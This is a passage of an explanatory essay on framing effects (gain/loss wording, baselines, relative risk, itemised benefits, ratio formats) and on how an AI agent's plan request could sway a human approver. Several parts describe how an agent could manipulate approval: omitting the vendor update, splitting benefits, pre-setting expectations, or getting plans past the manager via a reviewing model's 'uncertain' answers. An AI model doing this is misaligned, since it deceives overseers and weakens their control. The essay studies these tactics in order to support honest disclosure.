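| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

Nearly all the changes (98.1%) involved the answer "uncertain", and most went in the direction the labels suggest, with less support for the action under loss wording. In 1,301 groups, a model was uncertain under gain wording and advised against the action under loss wording. In another 681, it advised the action under gain wording and was uncertain under loss wording. Together these make up 92% of the changes. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were stable on money gambles, but that stability does not carry over to this kind of advice, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also reasoning models.

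Three people then rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model or wording had produced them. They found that answers to the loss wording presented the action as riskier and guided the user more directly. The raters agreed with each other only moderately on risk and less on directness.

The extra risk score shrank as success became more likely, from 0.54 at a 20% chance of a good outcome to 0.11 at 80%. If the trend continues, wording would barely affect a model's risk score for the hospital's move, which has a 97% chance of working, but Zhang and colleagues did not test probabilities that high.

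Language models can also give different answers when asked the same question again. To separate this variation from the effect of framing, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and gave each version to three of the models three times. The recommendation changed in 7.1% of comparisons between repeats of the same wording and in 34.2% of comparisons between gain and loss wording.

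They then tried two remedies on these scenarios. Instructing the model to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative lowered the rate at which answers changed from 34.2% to 22.8%. Restating the probability in a standard form that gives both sides, such as "the probability that the move works is 97%; the probability that it fails is 3%", was more effective, lowering the rate to 6.7%. That is about the same as when a model answers one wording repeatedly.

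Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated the second remedy in 1986. They argued that choices would stay the same across different wordings if people converted every description into a standard form before evaluating it, but that people don't do this on their own. The remedy's success is less surprising than it looks from the numbers, because once the gain and loss versions become the same sentence, only random variation can make the answers differ. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the advice improved, and they had no correct answers to compare it with. Most of the scenarios leave out what the person wants or how much loss they could bear, so "uncertain" may often be the best reply.

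A standard form may not be neutral either. The one in this study always puts the good outcome first, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the reverse order. Mazur and Hickam's patients saw both kinds of figure but still chose as if they had seen only one.

For an approver, the practical risk depends on what happens to uncertain answers. Suppose the hospital lets a reviewing model approve routine plans and sends a plan to the manager whenever the model's answer is uncertain. In about 10% of Zhang and colleagues' groups, the model's answer was yes under gain wording and uncertain under loss wording. An agent that always reported success rates could then get some plans through without the manager seeing them, even though the reviewing model's answer almost never changed from no to yes.

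When the manager and the model have both read the same success rate, the model's approval partly repeats the wording's effect on the manager, although it may look like a second opinion. No one in this study received the advice and acted on it, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

The hospital could reduce the problem by having separate software convert the agent's probabilities into the standard form before the model or the manager reads them. The agent would then no longer choose between reporting a 97% chance of success and a 3% chance of failure. The request would still need to state that success saves 1,000 hours and failure loses 4,000, because no one can judge whether a 3% chance of failure is acceptable without both figures.

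## The baseline from which a plan's outcomes are measured

A saving of 850 staff-hours is a gain only relative to a baseline. The hospital's Saturday move saves that many hours on average when the agent measures from the present, but the agent could use other baselines. The table lists six, with invented figures for the hospital.

| Baseline | Hours saved relative to today | Average result of the move |
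|---|---|---|
| The present state | 0 | +850 |
| Last year, when bookings took 300 more hours | −300 | +1,150 |
| The hospital's target | 1,000 | −150 |
| The forecast in this year's budget | 600 | +250 |
| The worst alternative, an emergency replacement | −2,000 | +2,850 |
| No plan, which means waiting for a vendor's update | 900 | −50 |

All six results are correct and describe the same move. In the last row, the vendor of the old system is preparing an update that is certain to save 900 hours. Compared with waiting for it, a successful move gains only 100 hours and a failed one loses 4,900, so the average is (0.97 × 100) − (0.03 × 4,900) = 97 − 147 = −50 hours.

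### Restating an outcome and leaving out an alternative

A manager who knows the baselines can convert any of these figures into any other. Changing the baseline subtracts the same number of hours from every option, so by expected value, waiting is always 50 hours better than the move. Under prospect theory, a change of baseline can reverse a choice, as it did when the alternative was a small upgrade, but it does not do so here. The table gives the median manager's scores, and the earlier caution about such extreme probabilities applies to them too.

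| Counted from | Move | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The present state | 98 | 398 |
| The target of 1,000 hours | −327 | −129 |
| Waiting for the update | −273 | 0 |

The manager prefers to wait in all three rows, so restating the outcomes doesn't change the decision in this example. But if the agent reports a saving of 850 hours and never mentions the update, the manager compares 98 with 0 and approves. The manager can't work out from the request that the update is coming, so the only protection is to ask what will happen if the answer is no.

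Some requests fall between these cases. "1,150 hours better than last year" is a harmless restatement if the agent adds that the hospital has already achieved 300 hours of that improvement. Without that information, the move gets credit for those 300 hours too.

### Relative and absolute reductions in risk

A proposer who claims to lower a risk has a similar choice. Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of a complication from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If *p*₀ is the risk without the treatment (the baseline risk) and *p*₁ the risk with it, there are three common ways to report the benefit:

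- The relative risk reduction is (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / *p*₀, or 50%. The treatment halves the risk.
- The absolute risk reduction is *p*₀ − *p*₁, or 0.1 percentage points.
- The number needed to treat is 1 / (*p*₀ − *p*₁), or 1,000. Doctors must treat 1,000 people to help one.

A reader can calculate the absolute reduction from the number needed to treat, and vice versa, but cannot calculate either from the relative reduction alone. Marcatto, Rolison and Ferrante (2013), in *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, point out that a treatment that halves the risk of death saves 50 lives in every 1,000 when the baseline risk is 10%, but only 5 when it is 1%. The three measures are equivalent when the baseline risk is also given.

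Many readers don't notice when a relative figure leaves out the underlying risk. In a survey published in 1993, 470 patients waiting at a rural hospital clinic chose between two equally effective drugs for an imaginary serious disease. About 57% chose the drug whose benefit was given in relative terms, 15% chose the one whose benefit was given in absolute terms, and only 16% said they had no preference. Further questions suggested that the patients had ignored the underlying risk and assumed that everyone would get the disease, in which case halving the risk would save half of them.

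Doctors respond in the same direction, though sometimes only slightly. In *Measured enthusiasm* (1992), Naylor, Chen and Strauss gave 100 clinicians in Toronto results from a real trial of a cholesterol drug and asked them to rate its effectiveness on an 11-point scale. Relative figures raised the ratings by no more than 0.6 points compared with absolute ones. When clinicians read the number needed to treat, which was 77 people taking the drug for five years to prevent one heart attack, they rated the drug 2.3 points lower than with the relative figure and 1.8 points lower than with the absolute one.

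In 2011, Akl, Oxman and colleagues pooled experiments like these for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Their review, *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, included 35 studies. The table gives its results in units close to Cohen's d. A positive number means the first format scored higher.

| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of benefit | Persuasiveness |
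|---|---|---|---|
| Relative against absolute | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative against number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute against number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

Relative figures were more persuasive than absolute ones but no easier to understand, though the estimate for understanding is imprecise. Health professionals and consumers did not differ overall. None of the comparisons measured people's behavior, which is one reason the reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality.

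A later and larger review, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), reached the same conclusion about relative figures. It covered 101 studies and found strong evidence that relative differences make a treatment seem more effective than absolute differences do. It found moderate to strong evidence that relative differences also change what people intend to do, but too little evidence to say whether the format affects trust.

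In the experiment closest to approving a plan, members of health authorities rated how willing they were to fund a breast-screening programme and a heart-rehabilitation programme. They read the same research results in four formats and gave both programmes the highest scores when the results were shown as a relative reduction in risk. The difference was larger for breast screening, where the outcome is rarer, as the arithmetic would suggest, because a rare risk can fall only by a small absolute amount. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the typical effect of such screening as a 25% lower risk of dying from breast cancer, or one fewer death among 1,000 women.

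### Whether stating the baseline risk is enough

If missing information caused the whole effect, adding the baseline risk would remove it. In *Effects of presenting the baseline risk when communicating absolute and relative risk*, Natter and Berry (2005) found that relative figures made a flu vaccine seem more effective and made people more inclined to have it. These differences disappeared when the description included the baseline risk.

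Marcatto and his co-authors found the opposite. They gave each of 95 physicians at an Italian hospital one of three descriptions of an imaginary drug for high blood pressure. The physicians rated the drug's effectiveness and their willingness to prescribe it, both on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Description of the drug | Effectiveness | Willingness to prescribe |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality fell from 7.8% to 6.3% | 1.22 | 1.19 |
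| Mortality fell by 20.3% | 2.07 | 1.73 |
| Mortality fell by 20.3%, from 7.8% | 2.24 | 2.06 |

The first and third descriptions contain the same information, apart from rounding, yet the physicians rated the drug one point higher on the third, which is a framing effect in the strict sense. Each group had only about 30 physicians, all from one hospital. Nobody has explained why the two studies disagree.

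One possible reason is that readers see the baseline risk but do not use it. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* tested dentists on a treatment for gum disease. Without treatment, 4 patients in 100 would lose several teeth. The treatment cut that risk by 25%, sparing 1 patient in 100, or by 50% with antibiotics, sparing 2. Many dentists who read the percentages were given the 4% figure but still answered 25 and 50, the same mistake the clinic patients made. Most dentists who read absolute numbers also got the benefit wrong, though the share was slightly smaller than among those who read percentages.

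The number needed to treat is an unreliable replacement. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* describes a study in which 80% of participants agreed that a drug was beneficial regardless of the number. Some of those who disagreed had misread the number.

Proposers can do the most damage by mixing relative and absolute figures. Suppose a new booking system would halve the share of patients sent to the wrong clinic, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and raise the share of lost bookings by 0.1 percentage points. The first change sounds large and the second negligible, but each affects one patient in 1,000. The main argument in Cochrane's summary against reporting relative figures alone is that they do not allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms.

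Sellers favour relative figures. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals* cites a Canadian study of 22 advertisements that reported changes in patients' health. Half gave the relative reduction, and none gave the absolute reduction or the number needed to treat. The habit also extends beyond sellers. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, the main guidelines for reporting medical trials recommend giving both relative and absolute figures, but reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of trials do so.

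All of this evidence concerns text that people wrote about medical treatments, so managers reading an AI agent's account of a system change may respond more or less strongly.

### Targets and expectations as baselines

A manager may measure a plan's outcomes from a goal instead of the baseline in the request. *Goals as reference points* (Heath et al., 1999) argues that a goal works like the reference point in prospect theory, so missing it feels like a loss. Collins retells one of their problems in *Reference dependence*. Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally aims for 31 and Trish for 39, and both stop, very tired, at 35. Both have beaten their usual number by ten, but Sally will be pleased and Trish disappointed.

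Behaviour outside the laboratory fits this account. *Round Numbers as Goals* reports that professional baseball players try to end the season with a batting average just above .300. High-school students are also more likely to retake the SAT, an American college entrance test, after scoring just below a round number than just above one.

A plan may be judged against several targets at once. *Multiple Goals as Reference Points* found that when people considered their progress in their studies and their fitness, one success and one failure together felt worse than the sum of their feelings about each alone. If managers react to plans in the same way, an agent has a reason to leave the one target its plan would miss out of the proposal.

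Expectations may matter as much as goals. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, propose that people count from what they recently expected to happen. An employee who expected a salary of 60,000 dollars and gets 50,000 sees a loss, even if the old salary was lower. In the model, the utility of an outcome *c* has two parts:

$$u(c \mid r) = m(c) + n(c \mid r)$$

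Here *m* is the value of the outcome itself, and *n* is the feeling of gain or loss from comparing it with the expected outcome *r*. If the expectation is uncertain, people compare the outcome with each possibility. Someone who gets 50 dollars when the amount could have been 0 or 100 feels some gain compared with 0 and some loss compared with 100. A change of baseline affects only *n*, so wording has less influence in this model than in a theory that counts only gains and losses.

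On this account, an agent could influence an approval before it asks for one. The move's saving of 850 hours would look like a gain of 250 if the agent had told the manager last month to expect 600, but a shortfall of 150 if it had promised 1,000. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that feelings lag behind beliefs, so a new baseline in the request itself may come too late. Someone who learns that a long-expected 100 dollars is not coming will still feel the loss five minutes later. For the same reason, people may still measure outcomes after an accident from the state before it.

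Kőszegi and Rabin did not establish any of this by experiment. They call their assumption extreme and defend it mainly on the grounds that it reconciles existing results. Experiments that seemed to show people measuring outcomes from their current situation are equally consistent with people measuring from what they expect, because the participants had no reason to expect a change.

*Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) reports three studies in which people's feelings about the reference point helped predict their risky choices. People who feel good about it are often loss averse, while those who feel bad about it often give gains more weight than losses. A manager who is fed up with the old booking system may therefore be more willing to gamble on a new one than the median parameters suggest.

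### Which baseline an honest proposer should use

The manager is choosing between a future with the plan and one without it, which is a reason to measure the plan's outcomes against a forecast of what will happen if the manager refuses. Measuring from today credits the move with 900 hours that the hospital could save by waiting.

Comparing a plan with the no-plan forecast can make the plan look better than comparing it with today. Suppose there were no update and the old system was deteriorating, so that keeping it would take an extra 500 hours over the year. The move would then save 1,350 hours compared with refusing it, and a request that used today as the baseline would understate that benefit.

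The objection is that nobody can check a forecast the way a manager can check this year's hours. The proposer can also slant the forecast, and a small change may be enough to reverse the comparison. Suppose the vendor's update might not arrive this year, in which case waiting saves nothing. Waiting and moving are then equally good if the chance that it arrives is 850 / 900, or about 94%. An agent that put the chance at 90% would report the move as 40 hours better than waiting. One that put it at 98% would report the move as 32 hours worse, and few managers could say which estimate was right.

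"No plan" can also mean that the hospital waits for the update, buys another system or asks the agent for a different proposal. An agent that compares its plan with the weakest of these is again measuring outcomes from the worst alternative. The present state is not a neutral baseline either, because people tend to favour leaving things as they are.

A reasonable request would include both comparisons: +850 hours compared with today, which the manager can check, and −50 compared with waiting, which assumes the update is certain to arrive. It would also state that the recommendation changes if the chance of arrival falls below 94%. For a change in risk, it would include the rates with and without the plan, since a reader can work out all three formats from those. The forecast should come from someone other than the agent, such as the hospital's IT department. The vendor knows most about the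 update but has a reason to want the hospital to wait.

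## Listing benefits separately and adding costs together

Most plans have several benefits and costs, and the proposer decides whether to list them separately or combine them. The hospital's agent could write that the Saturday move saves 1,000 staff-hours, or that it saves 600 hours at reception and 400 in the records office. The expected value is the same, but the two versions have different values under prospect theory. Thaler (1985), in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, worked out when people should feel better off valuing two outcomes separately and when they should feel better off valuing the sum.

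### Four principles from the value function

Thaler's argument relies only on loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, which makes the value function steepest near the reference point. Let *x* and *y* be two positive amounts.

- **Separate gains:** *v*(*x*) + *v*(*y*) > *v*(*x* + *y*). A gain with its own line starts from zero, where the curve is steep. Added to another gain, it falls on a flatter part.
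- **Combine losses:** *v*(−*x*) + *v*(−*y*) < *v*(−*x* − *y*). For the same reason, a second loss hurts less as an addition to the first than as a loss of its own.
- **Set a loss against a larger gain:** if *x* > *y*, then *v*(*x*) + *v*(−*y*) < *v*(*x* − *y*). A loss on its own line carries the extra weight of loss aversion, but subtracted from a gain it only makes the gain smaller.
- **Keep a small gain apart from a large loss:** if *x* is small enough compared with *y*, then *v*(*x*) + *v*(−*y*) > *v*(*x* − *y*). Making a huge loss slightly smaller is barely noticeable, while a small gain on its own line is a "silver lining".

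The table applies the median parameters to the hospital, treating every outcome as certain. The assumed losses from a failed move are 2,500 hours of rebooking patients and 1,500 hours of overtime. The last two rows add invented items: 200 hours of staff training, and tidier records that save 10 hours even if the move fails.

| Outcomes | Score when listed apart | Score as one figure |
|---|---|---|
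| Savings of 600 and 400 hours | 473 | 437 |
| Losses of 2,500 and 1,500 hours | −3,603 | −3,327 |
| Saving of 1,000 hours, cost of 200 | 198 | 359 |
| Loss of 4,000 hours, saving of 10 | −3,319.0 | −3,319.2 |

The third principle makes the largest proportional difference to the scores here, since listing the cost separately cuts the score by almost half. A separately listed cost of just 400 hours would cancel the saving of 1,000. The fourth principle makes almost no difference, because with these parameters separating the loss from the gain helps only when the loss is at least about 300 times the gain. In Thaler's example, a gain of $40 and a loss of $6,000, the loss is only 150 times the gain. He was reasoning from the general shape of the curve, seven years before Tversky and Kahneman published their estimates.

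Listing the benefits separately can change a decision. With one total for each outcome, the move scored 98, slightly less than the 106 for the small upgrade that would certainly save 200 hours. If the agent lists the 600 and the 400 hours separately but keeps the 4,000-hour loss as one figure, the move scores 129 and the median manager prefers it. If the agent splits only the loss, the move scores 76. A plan certain to save about 250 hours would also score 129, and one certain to save about 136 hours would score 76. The earlier caution about extreme probabilities applies to these scores too.

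An itemised list contains more information than a total. The manager can add 600 and 400 to get 1,000 but cannot work out the parts from the total. This matters most when a proposer subtracts costs from benefits, because a manager who reads only "saves 800 hours" will not know that the plan requires 200 hours of training.

Concealing such a cost may upset a manager more than disclosing it at the start. Thaler compares two employees who each expect a Christmas bonus of 300 dollars. One receives 250. The other receives 300 and learns a week later that 50 of it was paid by mistake and must be returned. Thaler thinks the second is clearly more upset, because the 50 dollars is felt as a separate loss. A manager who approved a saving of 1,000 hours and then heard about the training would be in the same position as the second employee.

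### Whether people want their losses combined

Thaler checked the principles with 87 Cornell students, who read about pairs of people with the same financial result and judged which person was happier or more upset. Fifty-six thought someone who won lottery prizes of $50 and $25 would be happier than someone who won $75 at once, and 16 thought the reverse. Sixty-six thought two tax bills, for $100 and $50, would be more upsetting than one for $150. Sixty-one thought a person who won $20 would be happier than one who won $100 and paid $80 for a damaged rug.

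The fourth pair tested the silver lining. One man paid 200 dollars for a car repair and won 25 dollars the same day. Another paid 175 dollars for a repair and won nothing. Sixty-three students expected the second man to be more upset. The loss was only eight times the gain, so people seem to value a silver lining much more than the median parameters imply.

These answers are about other people's moods. The tax bills also differed in the number of mistakes, since two letters meant two mistakes, as well as in layout. Thaler warned that people may be unable to combine two losses when someone presents them separately.

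Later tests supported the principle for gains better than the one for losses. In 1990, Thaler and Eric Johnson asked whether people would rather have two events happen on the same day or on different days. Most wanted gains on different days, as the theory predicts, but most wanted losses on different days as well. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer also found in 1991 that people often prefer to keep bad events apart. This may be because a first loss leaves people more sensitive to the next one until they recover.

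Evers, Imas and Kang (2022), in *On the role of similarity in mental accounting and hedonic editing*, propose that people automatically put outcomes that share obvious features into one mental account and value them together, but put unlike outcomes into separate accounts. Two similar losses should therefore hurt less when they come close together, because they merge, while two unlike losses would not merge and are better spread out. Similar gains should be better apart, because merging reduces their value, while unlike gains can come together without this loss. Six studies supported these predictions, and the theory explains why earlier tests, which did not consider similarity, had such mixed results.

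All of these tests of timing are only indirect evidence about how to lay out a request, since a manager who reads about two costs learns of them at the same moment whether they take up one line or two. But if similarity has the same effect in a written request as it does over time, the agent gains little from listing 600 and 400 staff-hours separately, because the manager will add them up anyway. The agent would do better to describe different kinds of benefits, such as shorter queues, fewer lost records and a cheaper licence, and to express every cost in staff-hours. Similarity also limits the third principle. Thaler remarks that winning 100 dollars does not cancel a toothache. Likewise, a saving in staff time may not cancel a missed cancer appointment.

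### How naming the causes of a risk changes its apparent probability

Thaler's principles deal with how good or bad the outcomes seem. How likely a failure seems can also depend on how many lines it gets. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis *H*, as opposed to an alternative *A*, depends on the support *s* that each description brings to mind:

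$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

Here, support means the strength of the evidence a person perceives for a description. Dividing a hypothesis into named cases, which researchers call unpacking, can raise its support, either by reminding people of cases they had overlooked or by making familiar ones more prominent. Suppose "the move fails" has a support of 1 and "the move works" has a support of 9, so the manager puts the chance of failure at 10%. If naming a corrupted transfer, a network fault and a staff lockout doubles the support for failure, the estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18%. Naming the ways the move could succeed would lower the estimate again.

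Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect among doctors, who make such judgments for a living. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors estimated the chances of two diagnoses and of "none of the above", which they put at 50% on average. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, which the first group's "none of the above" had covered. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, and their estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

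In a second test, 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man with a heart attack. Their average estimates for the four added up to 164%, although the man could have only one of the outcomes. When medical students judged either "survive this hospitalization" or "die during this hospitalization", the averages added up to 99%. So people underestimate the possibilities a description leaves unnamed, rather than simply overestimating whatever they are asked about.

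Unpacking does not always make a risk seem likelier. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) reports that naming typical cases had no effect and that naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) describes an earlier experiment with 162 students that showed the same pattern. In one item, students read about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals. One group judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Other groups judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or horses or some other types. The table gives the average estimate across the seven items analysed.

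| Description of the event | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No example named | 56.2% |
| A typical example named, such as tarantulas | 57.3% |
| An atypical example named, such as horses | 44.6% |

Support theory in its original form cannot explain the last row, because adding a case should never reduce support. Sloman and colleagues suggest that people judge a category by a few examples, and that a named example replaces the ones they would have thought of themselves. An agent could therefore make failure seem less likely by writing "a flood in the server room, a fire or some other fault" instead of "a fault". Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, report that the same account has predicted people's estimates of spending and of how long tasks will take, both of which matter in most plans. In their four experiments, with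 1,115 people, varied examples led to higher estimates than similar ones.

Adding detail can also lower people's estimates of how likely an event is. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found across six studies that breaking an event into cases often made it seem less likely, especially when people would have thought of those cases anyway. They attribute this to the longer description being harder to process, which people take as a sign that the event is improbable.

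### When the request already states the probability

Even when a request states the chance of failure, as it should, the way the risk is described affects how large that figure feels to the manager. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. The participants then marked how likely infection was on a slider without numbers, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. Those who read about one type of flea averaged 56.2. Those who read a list of seven types averaged 61.1, as support theory predicts. But those who read the same list with a probability beside each flea, such as 8%, averaged 47.9.

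The drop also appeared for a good outcome, when a spice had a 70% chance of strengthening the immune system. In another experiment, participants read that a medicine caused headaches in 70% of users through one protein. Some also read that it caused headaches in a further 0.001% through a second protein. Those participants rated a headache as less likely than the others did, although its probability was slightly higher.

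Karmarkar and Kupor think that small numbers prompt thoughts about why the outcome might not happen. Replications suggest instead that much of the drop comes from a minority of readers who overlook the total or average the parts. The effect disappeared when people first practised adding up a similar list. A full breakdown of risks therefore protects the hospital less than it appears to. An agent that divides the 3% into 1% for a corrupted transfer, 1% for a network fault and 1% for a lockout discloses more than one that reports only the total, but some managers may be less worried as a result.

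### Six benefits and "minor disruption possible"

Suppose the agent's request lists six benefits of the move, each with its own line and figure, and ends with "minor disruption possible". If the benefits are equal shares of the 1,000 hours and the manager values each one separately, they score 541 in total instead of 437. If the manager still counts the loss as a single 4,000, the whole plan scores 186, the same as a certain saving of about 380 hours. These scores are upper limits, because a manager who adds up the six figures would value the benefits at 437 again. The list may also count some hours twice, for example under both "fewer phone calls" and "less work at reception".

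Support theory barely applies to the six benefits, because they would all arrive together and are not alternative ways for one event to happen. It does apply to the last line, which names no cause of failure. But that line is also a worse description than any in these experiments. It omits the 3% and the 4,000 hours, and "minor" is false if the move fails, so the main problem is incomplete disclosure.

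Redelmeier and colleagues ran the closest test of such a line. They asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with lupus, fever and a headache. Half read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", a mild condition that does not normally call for a scan. The rest read a list that also named four serious conditions, such as bleeding around the brain. The scan was recommended by 20% of those who saw only the mild example and 32% of those who saw the full list. The students could have thought of the serious conditions themselves, but they may also have taken the longer list as a hint from whoever wrote it.

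That study measured the decision to order a test, not to accept someone else's plan. In the other experiments, people judged whose day seemed better, said when they wanted events to happen, or judged how likely an outcome seemed. None of these experiments had people approve or refuse a whole plan that listed its benefits separately and its costs as one total, and none involved an AI proposer. The claim that this layout wins approval is therefore an inference from stated preferences and probability judgments.

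Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. For the hospital, that would mean giving the loss of 4,000 hours as much space as the saving of 1,000, and naming the likely causes of failure beside their total of 3%. The level of detail can still affect the result even when it is equal. The move scores 107 and narrowly beats the 200-hour upgrade if the saving and the loss are each split in two, but it narrowly loses if each is given as a single total. The choice is close under either layout, though, and the manager can see from the figures why it is close.

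## Risks given as counts, percentages and ratios

A proposer who states the chance of failure still has to choose how to write the number. The hospital's agent can write that the Saturday move has a 3% chance of failing, or that 3 in 100 such moves fail, or 300 in 10,000, or 1 in 33. Gain and loss wording changes which outcome a description mentions, but these four versions all mention failure and differ only in number format. The numbers are equal apart from a small rounding error in the last (1 in 33 is 3.03%). Under prospect theory, they have practically the same decision weight, so the theory predicts the same answer to all four.

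People often respond differently to the same risk when it is given as a count, a percentage or a ratio. Ratio bias is the tendency to judge the same chance as greater when the ratio contains larger numbers, so that 300 in 10,000 seems more likely than 3 in 100. The usual explanation is denominator neglect, which means focusing on the number of cases and giving too little weight to the total.

### Beans, deaths and discharged patients

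Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, offered people a dollar each time they drew a red jelly bean. They could draw from a small bowl, where 1 bean in 10 was red, or from a large one with more red beans but worse odds. According to *Innumeracy and Incentives*, 61% chose the large bowl when 9 of its 100 beans were red, and 40% still chose it when only 7 were. Choosing the large bowl cost them an average of only one to three cents a draw. Denes-Raj and Epstein report that participants knew the odds were against them but felt luckier with more red beans. When drawing a red bean lost them a dollar instead, the results were similar but less extreme.

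The error also appears in Japan. In *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan*, 73.4% of participants who passed an attention check chose the better odds in a task of this kind, compared with 61.5% of those who failed. Careless reading explains some of the wrong choices, but more than a quarter of attentive participants made them too.

*When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous Than 24.14%* (Yamagishi, 1997) reports a larger mistake. Participants rated the riskiness of 11 well-known causes of death in two sessions a week apart, seeing deaths per 100 people in one and deaths per 10,000 in the other. Ratings were consistently higher with the larger denominator, according to *How to Make a Risk Seem Riskier*. Participants rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly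 twice the first. But Yamagishi gave the denominator only at the start of each session, so some participants may have forgotten it.

In the study closest to an approval decision, *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read summaries of real patients in hospital with mental disorders and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. Slovic and colleagues found that a risk of "2 out of 10" seemed much higher than a risk of 20%. A follow-up paper, *Communicating Violence Risk*, reports that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely".

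Later studies have mostly found that percentages seem less alarming than counts. In *Communicating Personalized Risks from COVID-19*, the same risk seemed 11 percentage points higher when written as a number in 100 than as a percentage, 13 points higher as a number in 1,000 and 30 points higher as "1 in X". In *Effects of Likelihood Framing on Side Effect Expectations and Nocebo Side Effects*, counts made side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of four scenarios.

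The evidence that a larger denominator raises perceived risk is weaker. Jie (2022), in *Frequency or Total Number?*, asked 350 people to imagine a business trip to a country of a billion people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Infection rates of 1 in 10,000, 10 in 100,000 and 100 in 1,000,000 seemed equally risky to them. Jie suggests that people sort denominators into broad ranges and notice a change only when it crosses into another range.

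### The "1 in X" effect

In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011) found that a risk seems higher when written as "1 in X" than as an equivalent ratio with a larger numerator. If people only neglected denominators, the opposite would happen, and 1 in 33 would seem the smallest of the hospital's ratios. Each participant read about one risk in one format and rated how high the probability seemed. The participants were mostly maternity patients and office workers in Italy.

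| Risk | First ratio and mean rating | Second ratio and mean rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 1 in 200: 3.8 | 5 in 1,000: 3.1 | 7 points |
| Hepatitis A | 1 in 200: 3.9 | 5 in 1,000: 2.9 | 7 points |
| Down syndrome | 1 in 12: 7.5 | 10 in 120: 6.2 | 11 points |
| Down syndrome | 3 in 48: 3.9 | 10 in 160: 3.7 | 7 points |
| Domestic violence | 2 in 5: 5.0 | 40 in 100: 4.9 | 7 points |

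The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The effect appeared only when one ratio began with 1, so a general preference for small denominators cannot explain it.

In *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) reported five replications, three of which gave no significant result. Pooling the replications with the original experiments produced 11 comparisons with 1,131 people and an effect of 0.42, on a scale close to Cohen's d. The effect is therefore probably real, but smaller than the first experiments suggested.

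The format effect also appears in choices with real money. In *The Effect of the 1-in-X Numerical Format on Choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) gave 1,039 people a pound each. They could give up a few pence for certain or take a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. In three samples where the certain loss was 5 pence, which makes the options equal on average, 46% took the gamble when the risk was written as "1 in 20" and 63% when it was written as "5 in 100". The gap was 18 points when the certain loss was 6 pence, but it disappeared at 7 pence. This suggests that the format matters most when a decision is close, although the sums were tiny.

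The 1 in X format is also common, so a manager who reads "1 in 33" would have no reason to suspect an attempt at persuasion. Sirota reports that 80.4% of British family doctors in one survey preferred to describe prenatal risks this way.

### Competing explanations

One explanation, which Slovic and colleagues give for their result, is that counts evoke frightening images. "20 out of 100 patients" brings violent patients to mind in a way that "20% likely" may not. The size of the number cannot explain the difference, because 20 appears in both versions. A single case may be even easier to imagine, which would explain the 1 in X effect.

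Jie describes a related theory that Jonathan Koehler and Laura Macchi proposed in 2004. They argued that people give an unlikely event more weight when they can think of an example, but that further examples add little. They tested this with evidence in a murder case. If 0.001% of innocent people would match a blood sample, a town of 500 would contain no such person, while a town of 5 million would contain about 50. The match seemed stronger evidence of guilt when the town was small. The theory fits Jie's finding that three equal infection rates seemed equally risky, but it does not fit people's choice of the large bowl of beans.

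Weak numeracy may also help explain these effects, but the evidence is mixed. *Heuristics and Biases* links numeracy, general ability and reflectiveness to correct answers on a set of problems that included eight on ratio bias. Yet many people who chose the large bowl knew that its odds were worse, and Sirota and colleagues found that numeracy made no difference to the 1 in X effect. Pighin and colleagues found that 56 Italian doctors rated 1 in 200 and 5 in 1,000 the same, at 4.5, and suggest that daily use had made the doctors less sensitive to the format. However, the format still affected the clinicians who read about violent patients, despite their professional experience.

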